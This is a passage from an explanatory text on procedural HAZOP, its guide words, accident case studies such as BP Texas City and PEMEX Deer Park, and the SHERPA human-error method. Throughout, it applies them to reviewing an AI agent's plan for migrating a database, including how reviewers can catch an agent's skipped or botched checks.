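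A company could likewise require the full form only for steps that are hard to reverse and for the checks that protect them. In the database plan, these would be the backup test, the comparison, the switch and the deletion. The announcement can stay as one line. The company, not the agent, should decide which steps need the full form, for instance by listing every command that deletes or overwrites data, because an agent that wrongly thinks a step is harmless would also use the short form for it. Software can check some preconditions directly, which leaves the reviewer more time for the others.

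A neat plan may also get less scrutiny than it deserves. A language model can fill in six fields fluently even for a step that should not be there, and the form does not reveal missing steps. A step might also name an exact object that is the wrong one. The reviewer can guard against this by querying the server to confirm which database is live, and by having the agent rehearse the plan on a test copy, much as HSE recommends a walk-through at the plant.

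US regulators changed their inspections in a similar way. They had been assessing whether nuclear plants were following their submitted programmes for producing the new emergency procedures. According to NRC's *Inspection Procedure for Upgraded Emergency Operating Procedures*, the staff suspended that work in early 1988 and concentrated more on whether the procedures were technically sound and whether operators could use them.

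## Procedural HAZOP: applying guide words to each step

Even a clear and accurate procedure can lead to an accident if someone departs from it. In a procedural HAZOP, a team looks for such departures and decides whether the existing safeguards are good enough.

The most detailed public account is *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* (Tew and Bridges, 2017). Both work for the Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that sells these reviews. They also contributed the section on procedures in a standard American handbook, the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Guidelines for Hazard Evaluation Procedures* (2008), so it is not an independent check on their paper, although a committee drawn mostly from industrial companies oversaw the handbook.

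The basic method has independent support. Rausand, a Norwegian academic, gives much the same outline. The International Electrotechnical Commission's 2016 standard, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)*, includes a worked example on procedures, and so does Crawley and Tyler's *HAZOP: Guide to Best Practice* (2015). There is much less support for the consultants' rules about which procedures deserve the most effort and which steps a team can leave out.

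### Preparing the procedure

The team first states the starting conditions, which must be true when the operator reaches step 1. In the database plan, the old database is live, the new one is empty, and the agent has permission to change both. If the new database still holds records from an earlier trial, the copy will contain duplicates even if the agent carries out every step correctly. Rausand has teams apply the guide words to the starting conditions as well as to the steps.

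The team then splits each written step into single actions, one for each verb. Tew and Bridges warn that what looks like one step may be three or five. "Drain and flush the tank" is two actions, and an operator could do either one badly or do them in the wrong order.

Tew and Bridges advise against reviewing a procedure that is less than about 90% accurate. The company should rewrite it first, because otherwise the team will spend its time on steps that nobody carries out as written. The 90% threshold is a rule of thumb, but the reasoning is sound. A walk through the plant with an operator will usually show how much actual practice differs from the written procedure.

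The team is much like that of an ordinary HAZOP, except that operators matter more. Tew and Bridges want two operators, one senior and one junior. This seems sensible, since the senior operator knows how the equipment behaves and the junior one is more likely to notice an instruction that would confuse a newcomer. Rausand wants a leader with no responsibility for the work under review, and lists "This is my design/procedure" among the attitudes that spoil meetings.

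### The guide words

Tew and Bridges use seven guide words, counting "other than" and "reverse" as one, plus an optional eighth, "missing", which practitioners added in the early 1990s. The examples below come from the database plan.

| Guide word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The procedure lacks a step or precaution that should come before this one | No step backs up the new database before the agent deletes the old one |
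| Skip | The operator does not do what the step intends | The agent never stops writes, so the copy lacks changes that customers make during the copying |
| Part of | The operator achieves only some of the intention | The agent copies customers' names and addresses but not their orders |
| More | The operator does too much, or works too fast | The agent copies so fast that customers can no longer look anything up in the old database |
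| Less | The operator does too little, or works too slowly | The agent compares 1,000 records out of two million |
| Out of sequence | The operator does the step too early | The agent switches the application over before comparing the databases |
| As well as | The operator does the step correctly, but something else happens too | While copying, the agent also merges records that it takes for duplicates |
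| Other than, or reverse | The operator acts on the wrong object, or acts in the wrong way | The agent deletes the new database, or copies from the new one to the old |

Not every guide word applies to every step. "More" has no meaning for a switch that is either on or off. "Part of" mostly applies to a step with several nearly simultaneous actions, such as "open valves A, B and C", so a team that has split the procedure into single actions will rarely need it. "Other than" always implies "skip" as well, because an operator who opens the wrong valve has also left the right one shut. The team has to consider the consequences of both errors.

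As defined here, "out of sequence" covers only a step done too early. A step done too late often shows up as a later step done too early, but a delay that doesn't change the order is missed. Some lists add "early" and "late" for this reason. *Performing HAZOP of Startup/Shutdown Procedures* (Ebrahim and Luna, 2013) describes a review built around sequence, delay and missing steps. The review produces, among other things, a list of "permissives", the conditions that must hold before a step can begin.

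"Missing" differs from the other seven words because it concerns a fault in the procedure rather than in how someone carries it out. The set that Rausand adapts from Kirwan consists almost entirely of such prompts:

- unclear
- step in wrong place
- wrong action
- incorrect information
- step omitted (or too large for the operator to manage)
- step unsuccessful
- interference effects from others

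Rausand's remaining set pairs topics with typical deviations, including too few people, loss of power and weather beyond the permitted limits. This list would help a team planning a crane lift more than a team moving a database. Rausand describes the choice of guide words as flexible, so two competent teams may start from different prompts and find different hazards.

For each credible deviation, the team records the causes, consequences and safeguards, and makes a recommendation if the safeguards seem too weak. The causes should be more specific than "operator error". Tew and Bridges expect the team to find, for example, that the operator has two tasks to do at once, that the valves are poorly labeled, or that training gave the step too little emphasis. The team can then recommend a remedy for that cause instead of only telling people to be careful.

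### Using fewer guide words, or none

Applying eight guide words to a 50-step procedure produces 400 prompts. A shorter version uses two phrases, "step not performed" and "step performed wrong", and produces 100. The first covers the guide words "missing", "skip" and "part of", and the second covers the rest.

Guidance from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, also recommended analysing what would happen if a worker failed to perform a task or performed it incorrectly, before OSHA had a standard for chemical processes. Tew and Bridges write that ICI's engineers developed their guide words by expanding these two questions, and that procedural HAZOP is therefore the oldest form of the method. This is hard to reconcile with Crawley's history, in which HAZOP began with large continuous plants.

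In the short version, "performed wrong" replaces five guide words, so a team may think of one wrong action, record it and move on. Tew and Bridges acknowledge this weakness, and recommend the two phrases for less hazardous tasks or for leaders who know the full set well enough to supply the missing prompts themselves.

The third version, What-if, has no guide words. The team reads the whole procedure and, instead of going through every step, lists the mistakes that could lead to the consequences it cares about. It then works out causes and safeguards in the usual way.

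Before the meeting, the leader and an operator decide how much effort each procedure, or part of one, deserves. Tew and Bridges suggest:

- the full set where a deviation could have extremely large consequences
- the two phrases where the system is complex, mistakes are costly or several different consequences are possible
- What-if where the task is simple, low in hazard or very well understood

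They find that newly trained leaders often put too much work into these reviews, and that most procedures in a typical refinery or chemical plant need only What-if. They seldom use the full set. After a 2012 accident at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, their consultancy recommended the two phrases for critical procedures and What-if for all the others.

Ranking saves a lot of time, but like the stopping rule in hierarchical task analysis, it depends on someone judging the danger in advance. If a procedure ranks low because nobody has noticed its worst hazard, it will get the method with the fewest prompts, and the hazard may stay hidden. A cautious leader could rank procedures by the worst thing the equipment could do rather than by what people expect to go wrong. Then deleting the old database would get the full set of guide words, since the same command could destroy the new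 one, and announcing the maintenance window would get What-if.

### Batch and continuous processes

In a continuous process, such as refining crude oil, conditions stay roughly constant for long periods, and a HAZOP of the equipment covers normal operation fairly well. The team needs the procedural version mainly for start-up, shutdown and maintenance on running equipment. *Necessity of Performing Hazard Evaluations (PHAs) of Non-normal Modes of Operation* (Bridges and Marshall, 2016) reports that most continuous plants are shut down for 5% of the year or less, so operators get little practice at these tasks.

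A batch process has no steady state. The same vessel might be filling in the morning, heating at noon and emptying in the afternoon, so "no flow" in its inlet pipe is correct for most of the day but dangerous during the hour when the vessel should be filling. The sequence of steps is the normal operation, so a team that does not review the steps has not reviewed normal operation.

At each step of a batch, the team has to consider both the operator's action and the state of the equipment. If the step is "heat to 80°C", "more" covers an operator who sets the control to 90°C and a heater that fails to switch off. The same guide words can be used for batch and continuous plants, since Tew and Bridges derived their set from words already used for batch processes. Crawley and Tyler still give separate worked examples for a continuous operation, a batch operation and a procedure.

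Moving a database is more like starting up a continuous plant than running a batch, because the company does it rarely and some of the usual protections are off during the move.

### Step 2 of a cooling-water procedure

Tew and Bridges print part of a worksheet for a refinery alkylation unit that uses hydrofluoric acid to make a component of petrol. The procedure covers a cooling water failure. If the unit keeps feeding in olefin, one of the ingredients, after cooling is lost, the reaction can run away, becoming hotter and faster. In step 2, operators therefore "block in" the olefin feed to both reactors at the flow control valves.

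The team used the two phrases and gave each cause its own row. In shortened form, the worksheet reads:

| Phrase | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not performed | The operators miss one reactor after a misunderstanding between the control room and the field, or a control valve sticks open or leaks | Runaway reaction or overfilled reactor, with high pressure | Temperature, pressure and level alarms; flow reading; sound of flow through the valve | None |
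| Not performed | The operator leaves a bypass valve open because the procedure does not mention it, or the bypass leaks | As above | As above, plus training to check bypasses; the flow meter is probably too insensitive for a small leak | None |
| Not performed | The control-room operator does not command the control valve closed, because the procedure says "block in" instead of "close" | The valve may open fully at restart, giving poor product or a runaway reaction | Training to command the valve closed before sending someone to block it in | Adopt good writing rules, including common terms |
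| Performed wrong | The operator closes the valves before stopping the pump, mainly because the steps are in the wrong order | The pump runs against a closed line, which may damage its seal and cause a leak and a small fire | Step 3, which stops the pump; in practice operators usually do step 3 first | Move step 3 ahead of step 2 |
| Performed wrong | The field operator closes the valves on both sides of the control valve | Trapped liquid expands and may damage the valve | Training to close only one | None |

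Three of these rows describe faults in the procedure itself, which leaves out the bypass valve, uses an unclear phrase and puts two steps in the wrong order. The phrase "block in" is ambiguous because stopping the feed takes two people, a field operator who closes a valve by hand and a control-room operator who commands the automatic valve to close. Someone who took the phrase to mean only the hand valve would stop the flow and notice nothing wrong until restart.

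The order of steps 2 and 3 was a different sort of fault, because an operator who followed the procedure exactly would cause the problem. Experienced operators avoided it by departing from the text. The worksheet lists this habit and step 3 as safeguards, but the team was right to change the order, because a conscientious newcomer would follow the text and reach step 3 only after shutting the valves.

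Tew and Bridges stress that a hazard review is meant to find out what happens when people don't follow a procedure, not to check that the procedure is accurate. This review did both because the team kept looking for causes after identifying the deviation. Kirwan's prompts "step omitted", "unclear" and "step in wrong place" would have led the team to the same faults more directly.

The second row is less satisfactory. The team noticed that the procedure never mentions the bypass valve, but recommended no change and relied on training and alarms. An alarm helps only if someone responds to it, and during a cooling failure the operators may already have several to deal with. Including the step "check that the bypass is closed" would have added only one line to the procedure.

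The worksheet also links to entries in the earlier HAZOP of the equipment, such as the one on a high reaction rate, so the team didn't have to work out again what a runaway reaction would do. This saves time, but any consequence missing from the earlier study will probably be missing from the review of the procedure too.

### The Phillips review and the time a team needs

Bridges led a much larger review for Phillips 66 after a disaster at its plant in Pasadena, Texas, in 1989. In a settlement with OSHA, the company agreed that an independent consultant would lead hazard analyses of the rebuilt and surviving units. Bridges and Marshall report that OSHA, Phillips and Bridges together chose procedural HAZOP as the best way to find scenarios involving human error in start-up, shutdown and maintenance. The parties also commissioned a quantitative analysis of human reliability for one especially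 dangerous job, maintaining the settling legs of the polyethylene reactors while the reactors were running. The analysis was meant to ensure that the risk of another such accident was lower than the risk of driving to work.

A team that reviewed seven steps an hour would need 100 hours, or two and a half 40-hour weeks, to review 700 steps. It would have about eight and a half minutes for each step, which is a little over four minutes per prompt with two phrases and about one minute with eight guide words. One minute is enough only if most of the words plainly don't apply. A team of six would spend 600 person-hours on the review, and would need at least 50 sessions if it followed Rausand's advice to keep each session under two hours.

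A less experienced team might manage only two steps an hour, so the same 700 steps would take nearly nine weeks. The twelve-step database plan would take less than two hours at the faster pace and six hours at the slower one.

Companies that don't review their procedures usually say it takes too long. Tew and Bridges reply that teams spend too long on normal operation, and suggest spending about 65% of the meeting time on it and 35% on everything else. They also claim a return of nearly 1,000 to 1 on the cost of the reviews, mostly from avoiding catastrophes. This is weak evidence, because it depends on estimating accidents that never happened and comes from a firm that sells the reviews. But even a tiny fraction of that return would cover the cost of the reviews.

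### Leaving out the checks

To save time, one of Tew and Bridges's rules excludes from analysis any step that begins with "ensure", "check", "verify" or "inspect", and any step whose omission would merely remove one layer of protection. These steps will appear on the worksheet anyway, as safeguards against deviations in other steps. Tew and Bridges compare them to a relief valve, which a HAZOP of equipment lists as protection against high pressure and does not analyse separately.

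The rule avoids much repetition. If the team analysed "check that the valve is closed" after "close the valve", it would mostly write the same consequences twice. But the rule would also exclude four steps of the database plan, a third of the total. Three of them are checks: testing the backup, comparing the databases and looking for faults before the deletion. The fourth is making the backup, because skipping it removes only a layer of protection. These four steps provide most of the plan's protection against a mistake that permanently destroys records.

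A team can also rely too much on a check listed as a safeguard. The worksheet might show "restore test" next to "corrupt backup" without anyone having considered how the test could fail. The test might restore only the first table, or the agent might report success without checking the result. Tew and Bridges put the chance of a worker making a mistake when following a procedure at more than 1 in 100, and say it can reach 1 in 10 per task in unusual operations. At those rates, a team can't assume that someone has done a check just because the procedure includes it.

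Some checks can do harm directly. To test a backup, the agent has to restore it somewhere, and restoring a corrupt backup over the live database would destroy good records. The team would spot this hazard immediately using the guide word "other than", but only if they applied it to the test. Words such as "ensure" can also hide an action, since "ensure valve 12 is closed" may require someone to close it.

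The comparison with relief valves is weaker than it looks, because engineers calculate a relief valve's size and inspectors test it on a schedule, while a line in a procedure that says "check" usually has no inspector. Even relief valves can be inspected too rarely. One of Tew and Bridges's sample worksheets includes a criticism of a nine-year interval between inspections of an ammonia relief valve, when industry codes typically recommend one to four years.

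A team could keep most of the saving by skipping the guide words for a check only if the worksheet lists it as a safeguard against a particular deviation and someone has considered how it might fail or do damage. The team should still apply the guide words to any check that is the last safeguard before something irreversible.

### What US rules require

OSHA's process safety management standard requires sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals to carry out a hazard analysis that addresses "the hazards of the process" and human factors. According to an appendix, the analysis needs to address routine and non-routine activities. The standard does not require sites to apply guide words to each step of a procedure.

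Bridges and Marshall argue that companies have to analyse unusual operations because the standard makes no exception for them. Marshall worked for OSHA, but the paper is explicitly not OSHA policy. Some companies have replied that OSHA never told them to analyse their procedures. They are right that OSHA did not prescribe that method, but they have little excuse under the standard for ignoring the hazards of start-up.

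Past enforcement also supports Bridges and Marshall. In 1992, in the first major inspection under the standard, OSHA cited a company whose analyses had not addressed errors by control-room operators or mistakes in opening and isolating equipment. The following year, a heater exploded during start-up at Ashland Oil in Kentucky and killed a worker. The state regulator cited Ashland because its analysis of the unit had covered only normal operation. Under the settlement, Ashland rewrote all its procedures and redid its hazard analyses to include deviations from the steps in those procedures.

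The Environmental Protection Agency has a parallel rule to protect the public and the environment. Under that rule, the purpose of a hazard analysis is to examine equipment, systems and procedures in a "systematic, step-by-step way". This wording is closer to procedural HAZOP, though a company could still comply by using another method.

Bridges and Marshall say that only about 20% of the largest chemical, petrochemical and refining companies have adopted step-by-step analysis. Tew and Bridges say this figure is based on data from their consultancy's clients. These clients are probably more interested in such reviews than the average company, so the true share may be lower. Ebrahim and Luna blamed the shortage of start-up and shutdown reviews largely on the lack of a well-documented method, although the Center for Chemical Process Safety had published one five years earlier.

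Contra Costa County in California, which has several refineries, is more explicit. Its safety ordinance requires sites to analyse their procedures, and its auditors check whether a site has considered missed steps, steps out of sequence, and whether enough people will be available to do the task as written. None of the eight guide words would prompt a team to consider staffing, although "too few" in Rausand's list would.

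## Accidents during startup, shutdown and maintenance

The case for reviewing procedures depends heavily on accident figures. Bridges and Marshall report that 69% of 47 major accidents between 1987 and 2010 happened during non-routine operation, meaning startup, shutdown, maintenance and similar work. They also write that a continuous plant is 30 to 50 times more likely to have a major accident at those times. The 69% figure is close to right for the accidents on their list. The second figure is probably too high, although non-routine work does seem much more dangerous per hour than normal operation.

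### Counting the accidents

Bridges and Clark (2011), in *How to Efficiently Perform the Hazard Evaluation (PHA) Required for Non-Routine Modes*, printed the full list. They count 31 of the 47 accidents (66%) as non-routine. No whole number out of 47 gives 69%, so the later figure may be a slip. Bridges and Clark call the list a "random selection" but don't explain how they made it. Bridges and Marshall describe the same accidents as the 47 largest, which is hard to believe because one of them, a 2008 acid release in Pennsylvania, caused no deaths or injuries.

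Some of the accidents are also hard to classify. The list puts a 1997 explosion at Georgia-Pacific under normal operation, with the note "wrong sequence". It also puts a 2004 refinery release there, though workers were switching pumps at the time. Counting both as non-routine would raise the non-routine share to 70%.

The "30 to 50 times" compares accidents per unit of time. If non-routine work produces 69% of the accidents in 5% of the time, the ratio is

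(0.69 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (0.31 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 42.

Using 66% instead gives a ratio of 37. The 5% is a bigger problem. It is the share of the year for which a typical continuous plant is shut down, so it leaves out the hours of maintenance on running equipment, when eight of the 31 non-routine accidents happened. If those eight count as accidents during running time, the ratio falls to about 18. Five of the 47 accidents happened in batch operations, where the 5% doesn't apply.

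The percentage varies by source. Both papers cite 60 to 75% for 1970 to 1989, from a 1989 article by B. Rasmussen, and 70% from a poll of more than 50 clients. An abstract in the *2022 Spring Meeting and 18th Global Congress on Process Safety Proceedings* (2022) gives "about 80%" in an almost identical passage. AIChE's training course *PHA/HAZOP of Procedures (Hazard evaluation of non-routine operating modes)* advertises 75%, with 45% in startup alone, but only 13 of the 47 listed accidents (28%) happened during startup. Apart from Rasmussen's, these figures look more like one estimate rounded differently than separate measurements.

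*Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) report on an accident at Texas City, gives better outside evidence. In 1996 the oil company Amoco analysed 15 years of its own operations and concluded that incidents were ten times more likely during startup than in normal running. The Center for Chemical Process Safety had put the figure at five times. Neither figure covers maintenance, and Amoco counted incidents of all sizes, so they don't show whether a factor of 42 is right for major accidents. A factor of about ten is easier to defend and would still be a good reason to review a startup procedure.

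### Phillips, 1989

These ratios can't show whether a review would have prevented anything. For that, it is necessary to look at individual accidents.

At the Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, mistakes made while clearing a plugged settling leg on a reactor that was still running released flammable gas. The gas exploded and destroyed all three polyethylene plants. The death toll is usually given as 23. Bridges and Marshall give 23 when they describe the government's citation, but 24 in their case study.

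OSHA cited Phillips for failing to carry out a hazard analysis that covered human error. The critical part of work on an open reactor leg is keeping the leg isolated from the reactor. Applying either of the guidewords "skip" and "other than" to the isolation leads a team to consider what happens if someone opens the leg while it is still connected.

Raising this would probably have made a difference, since the later review of the rebuilt plant led to new interlocks (devices that block an unsafe action) and larger relief valves. But by then Phillips had lost an estimated $1.4 billion and had to comply with a settlement, so a team that asked for the same changes in 1988 might have had more trouble getting them.

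### BP Texas City, 2005

The Texas City accident happened while a crew was restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. Four of the steps went wrong, according to CSB:

| Step in the procedure | What the crew did | Guide word |
|---|---|---|
| Check all alarms and instruments | A supervisor stopped the checks for lack of time, then signed them off as complete | Skip |
| Fill the tower until the level reads 50% | The night shift filled it to a reading of 99% | More |
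| Set the outlet valve to automatic, so that liquid flows to storage | The day shift kept it closed for about three hours while more liquid came in | Skip |
| Heat by no more than 50°F an hour, to 275°F | The temperature rose by 73°F an hour, to 307°F | More |

The level instrument measured only part of the bottom nine feet of the tower. As the liquid rose far above that range, the reading drifted down, and the operator took this for the usual drop as a tower warms up. At 1:04 p.m. the instrument read 78%, or about 8 feet, when the true level was 158 feet.

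The operator had started to open the outlet valve about 20 minutes earlier. This was the correct action, but the hot liquid leaving the tower heated the liquid coming in, and the contents expanded until they overflowed the top. The liquid escaped through a stack and caught fire, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

BP had done a HAZOP of the equipment. Bridges and Clark write that the team considered continuous running and decided that the tower's second high-level switch was not critical. The team reasoned that instruments in neighbouring units would reveal a problem and that an operator would see the level through a sight glass twice a shift. Neither safeguard could be relied on during startup, because levels in the neighbouring units swing then anyway and the sight glass had been too dirty to read for several years.

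Bridges and Clark think a team reviewing the startup procedure would probably have identified the switch as critical. The team might then have recommended moving it higher and connecting it so that it cut off the feed.

This judgement is made with hindsight. The team would have needed little foresight to raise the deviation, since applying "more" to "fill the tower" gives an overfilled tower. They would have found it much harder to see how serious it was. Operators on the team could truthfully have said that they overfilled the tower at most startups and that nobody had treated this as abnormal, and the team would have had many other deviations to consider. A fairer test would give the old procedure to teams who had never heard of the accident and count how many recommended an automatic cut-off.

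The cut-off might not have worked either. The second high-level switch failed to sound that night, and nobody noticed. Connecting it to the feed would have helped only if BP had also tested it, but the supervisor had cancelled the alarm checks the day before. BP had put off repairing the level instrument until after the startup, although operators had reported that it was inaccurate. A review could have produced the right recommendation without changing anything on the tower. Tew and Bridges's time-saving rule would have excluded the cancelled checks from the review.

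### When crews routinely depart from the procedure

The crew's departures from the procedure were normal for that unit. CSB examined computer records of 19 startups over five years, including the last one. In 15 of them the liquid rose above the range of the level instrument, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. The level and the pressure both stayed within limits in only one startup.

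The operators kept the liquid level in the tower high because, if it fell too far, the flow to the furnace could stop, which would halt the startup and might damage the furnace. Over the 19 startups, the tower spent more than 50 hours above its high-level alarm and about five hours below its low-level alarm. The operators understood the danger of too little liquid but not of too much, and the procedure didn't explain why liquid had to keep flowing out.

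Managers had the computer records but did not review them effectively, and they certified the procedure as up to date every year. They also let operators and supervisors mark any step "not applicable" and do something else instead without analysing the risk. BP emphasised after the accident that following the procedure would have prevented it. That may be true, but the crews had learned that they couldn't rely on the procedure. It contained no method for handling the swings in level that occurred in 18 of the 19 startups.

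This is a problem for procedural HAZOP, which looks for departures from the written step. At Texas City, operators usually departed from the procedure. By Tew and Bridges's 90% rule, BP should probably have rewritten it before anyone reviewed it. But someone would first have had to discover that it was inaccurate, by asking the operators or reading the records.

A company reviewing an agent's plan can do the same if it has logs of similar jobs. If the restore test usually ran out of time in earlier database moves and the agent went ahead without it, the reviewer should expect that the test will probably be skipped again and find out why it takes so long.

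### Bayer CropScience, 2008

At Bayer's plant in Institute, West Virginia, a reaction ran out of control while operators were starting up a pesticide unit after lengthy maintenance, with safeguards bypassed. The explosion killed two people and injured eight. Bridges and Clark quote the federal investigators, who found that Bayer had not done a thorough hazard analysis and advised reviewing procedures step by step where a task depends heavily on operators' decisions.

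The investigators also told Bayer to check the assumptions in its hazard analyses, including the risk that someone would deliberately bypass a safeguard. The guide words are not very good at prompting a team to consider this risk. Bypassing a safeguard is usually not a step in the procedure, so "skip" does not apply. "As well as" can cover a bypass, since Bridges and Marshall include shortcuts in their definition, but a team could apply the guide word to every step without thinking of one.

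A more reliable method would be to ask whether each safeguard on the worksheet will be working at that step and who can turn it off. This would have exposed the unreadable sight glass at Texas City too. Its effect at Bayer would have depended on why the operators used the bypass. If they could not start the unit without the bypass, a warning in the procedure would have achieved little, and Bayer would have had to change the equipment.

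### PEMEX Deer Park, 2024

The accident at the PEMEX refinery in Deer Park, Texas, was simpler. CSB's *Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release at PEMEX Deer Park Refinery* (2026) describes two identical sets of equipment, one shut down for maintenance and the other running. A contractor's night crew had fitted 15 blinds, metal plates that block a pipe, in the idle set. Operators tagged the first 14. They could not easily reach the last, number 407, so they hung its tag on a railing above. The night crew also left red locking devices on the joints, a habit from work in a neighbouring unit.

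On 10 October another crew came to remove the blinds. Their permit required an operator to be present when they opened the pipes, but the operator left after the twelfth blind and the crew carried on. At blind 407 two workers found identical pipes five feet apart. They didn't see the tag, but they saw a locking device on one of the pipes and began to unbolt that pipe.

The crew was working on the wrong pipe, which was full of hydrogen sulfide, a highly toxic gas. The workers were breathing supplied air and had taken off their gas detectors, as the refinery's rules allowed, so they did not notice the leak until the joint burst open. One of them died, and so did a worker about 250 feet away in the next unit.

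The hazard review closest to the job was the permit. It required better breathing equipment for the last two blinds, but it gave the crew no reliable way to identify the pipe and did not address the danger to the many people working downwind. The guideword "other than" would have prompted reviewers to consider the possibility of work on the wrong pipe. This conclusion depends very little on hindsight, because the identical pipe was in plain view and the mistake is common. CSB describes two similar accidents in 2025 alone.

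Raising it would probably have prevented the deaths, because the refinery already had a remedy. Before anyone cut a pipe, an operator and the worker had to sign a piece of tape fixed to the exact spot. The refinery had never applied this rule to opening joints. It now requires signatures on a tag hung on the blind. Hospitals provide some evidence that such methods work. Those that adopted a set of measures to prevent surgery on the wrong part of the body cut the share of cases with identifiable risks by 46 to 63%, depending on the stage of care. These figures do not measure how many wrong operations took place.

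Reviewers using the guide word "skip" would have considered the operator's absence, but adding another reminder to the permit might not have helped, since the crew had already overlooked one. CSB suggests that requiring a separate permit for the dangerous blinds would probably have brought the operator back. Similarly, an agent can be denied permission to delete a database until the manager approves.

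One of the 2025 accidents shows that naming the exact object is not always enough. At Olin's plant in Freeport, Texas, the paperwork named the right part, but operators had emptied and tagged an identical one nearby. The maintenance workers followed the paperwork and released about 8,000 pounds of chlorine.

### How much does an ordinary HAZOP miss?

Bridges and Marshall claim that the usual reviews of continuous operation find only about 5 to 10% of the accident scenarios in startup, shutdown and maintenance on running equipment, but they cite no measurement. In the same abstract, they estimate that reviews miss perhaps 70% of non-routine scenarios, which would mean they find 30%. Bridges and Clark had earlier estimated that reviews miss 60 to 80%.

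*Lessons Learned from Scenarios Found during PHA* (Bridges and Bridges, 2020) repeats the 5 to 10% figure. It credits most of its introductory claims to an earlier paper and to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's handbook, whose section on procedures came from the same consultancy. The figure seems to be an experienced practitioner's impression. To measure it, someone would have to list a plant's non-routine scenarios as completely as possible, then count how many of them an ordinary HAZOP found without using the list.

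Bridges and Bridges give the nearest thing to a count, from an ethylene plant in Saudi Arabia. In 2019 a team there spent 14 days on a HAZOP of normal operation and then five days on one of the procedures, which produced 42 of the 115 safety-critical recommendations. Many only corrected the order or wording of steps, but 14 were for new or better protection against severe accidents.

One hazard was in the ethylene refrigeration system. If an operator added liquid before pressurising the system with vapour, the steel, which becomes brittle below −29°C, could cool to −89°C. A team could easily miss this "out of sequence" error if it considered only a system that was already running.

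These results support spending time on procedures, but they can't confirm the 5 to 10% figure because Bridges and Bridges don't report how many startup scenarios the team had already found in the first 14 days. They also estimate that the procedure review accounted for 80% of the total risk reduction, worth about $200 million.

Changes to equipment are more convincing evidence. Bridges and Clark report that a chemical complex with more than 3,000 relief valves resized about 3% of them, or roughly 90, to handle scenarios that only the non-routine analysis had found. This figure also comes from the consultancy, but a company is unlikely to resize that many valves unless its own engineers believe the scenarios could happen.

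## SHERPA and other methods for predicting human error

In a procedural HAZOP, the team applies the same guide words to every step, whether the operator is closing a valve or reading a gauge. SHERPA, which David Embrey presented in 1986, has a separate list of errors for each kind of step. Embrey designed it for nuclear power, petrochemicals and similar industries, but analysts have since used it on ticket machines, car radios and aircraft cockpits. A single analyst can apply it with advice from someone who knows the task.

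### The SHERPA procedure

*Human Factors Design Methods Review* (Salmon, Stanton and Walker, 2003) divides SHERPA into eight stages, starting with a hierarchical task analysis. The analyst then classifies each operation at the bottom level of that analysis as one of five types. Each type has its own *error modes*, which are observable ways of getting a step wrong.

| Type of step | Example | Error modes |
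|---|---|---|
| Action | Pressing a button | Too long or too short (A1); at the wrong time (A2); in the wrong direction (A3); too little or too much (A4); misaligned (A5); right action, wrong object (A6); wrong action, right object (A7); left out (A8); left unfinished (A9); wrong action, wrong object (A10) |
| Checking | Confirming a setting | Left out (C1); left unfinished (C2); right check, wrong object (C3); wrong check, right object (C4); at the wrong time (C5); wrong check, wrong object (C6) |
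| Retrieval | Reading a screen or manual | Nothing obtained (R1); wrong information (R2); only part of it (R3) |
| Communication | Telling a colleague | Nothing passed on (I1); wrong information (I2); only part of it (I3) |
| Selection | Choosing between options | No choice made (S1); wrong choice (S2) |

The analyst goes through the modes for that type and keeps the credible ones, meaning those that an expert in the task thinks could happen. Each credible error gets a description and five further entries:

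- the consequence
- the recovery step, which is a later step where someone could put the error right, or "none"
- the probability, which is low if the error has never happened, medium if it has happened before and high if it happens often
- whether the consequence is critical, by a definition agreed before the analysis
- a remedy, which may change the equipment, the training, the procedure or the organisation

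The probability scale is deliberately rough. Aviation regulators, for example, doubt that anyone can reliably quantify crew error. But an analyst who followed the scale's definitions literally would rate every error with an unused device as low probability, because no error with it has happened yet.

### Dialling 190 knots

Harris, Stanton and colleagues, in *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*, applied the method to an automatic landing at New Orleans. In such a landing, the pilot uses knobs to set targets such as speed and heading, and the autopilot flies the aircraft to match them. At step 3.2.1 the pilot checks the current airspeed, and at step 3.2.2 turns the speed knob until the display reads 190 knots.

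Turning a knob is an action, so the analyst considers all ten action modes. "Misaligned" means little for a knob, but several of the others are credible. Harris and colleagues print the entries for two of them:

| | Wrong direction (A3) | Wrong object (A6) |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The pilot turns the speed knob the wrong way | The pilot enters the speed with the heading knob |
| Consequence | The aircraft speeds up instead of slowing down | The autopilot tries to turn to a heading of 190, and the aircraft leaves its descent path |
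| Recovery | Step 3.2.1 | Immediate |
| Probability | Medium | Medium |
| Criticality | Medium | High |
| Remedies | Clearer labels; a sound that indicates an increase or decrease | Better labels; more space between the knobs |

A pilot could not spot the second error from the number alone, because 190 is both a reasonable speed and a valid heading. The error is also common. Of 46 airline pilots surveyed, 78% said they had at some time turned the heading knob instead of the speed knob, and 39% said they had turned the speed knob the wrong way. The survey didn't measure how often these errors happened per landing, but a rating of "medium", which Harris and colleagues define as having happened once or twice, looks too low for the heading knob.

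The recovery entry for the first error is also doubtful. Step 3.2.1 comes before the pilot touches the knob, so it can reveal the error only if the pilot goes back and repeats the step. The next airspeed check in the task analysis is step 3.4.1, after the pilot has moved the flaps. Someone relying on the worksheet could expect the crew to catch the error sooner than the procedure ensures.

### Checking and reading as steps

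Nine of SHERPA's 24 error modes concern checking and retrieval, whereas Tew and Bridges's rule for process plants excludes most checks from the analysis.

This difference matters for AI agents because an agent learns about the systems it works on mostly by reading tool outputs, the text that commands and other programs return. In step 3.2 of the database plan, the agent compares the old and new databases. It could compare the new database with itself (C3), which would show no differences however bad the copy was. It could count the records when it should compare their contents (C4), or read only the first page of a long report (R3). In each case the agent might sincerely report that the databases match. A reviewer couldn't detect the error from that report alone and would need to see the command and its full output.

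The checking modes don't cover a check that the agent does correctly but misinterprets, for example if the comparison lists 400 differing records and the agent dismisses them as rounding differences. To identify this error, the analyst could split the step into running the comparison (checking), reading the result (retrieval) and deciding whether to copy again (selection). "Wrong choice" would then apply to the decision.

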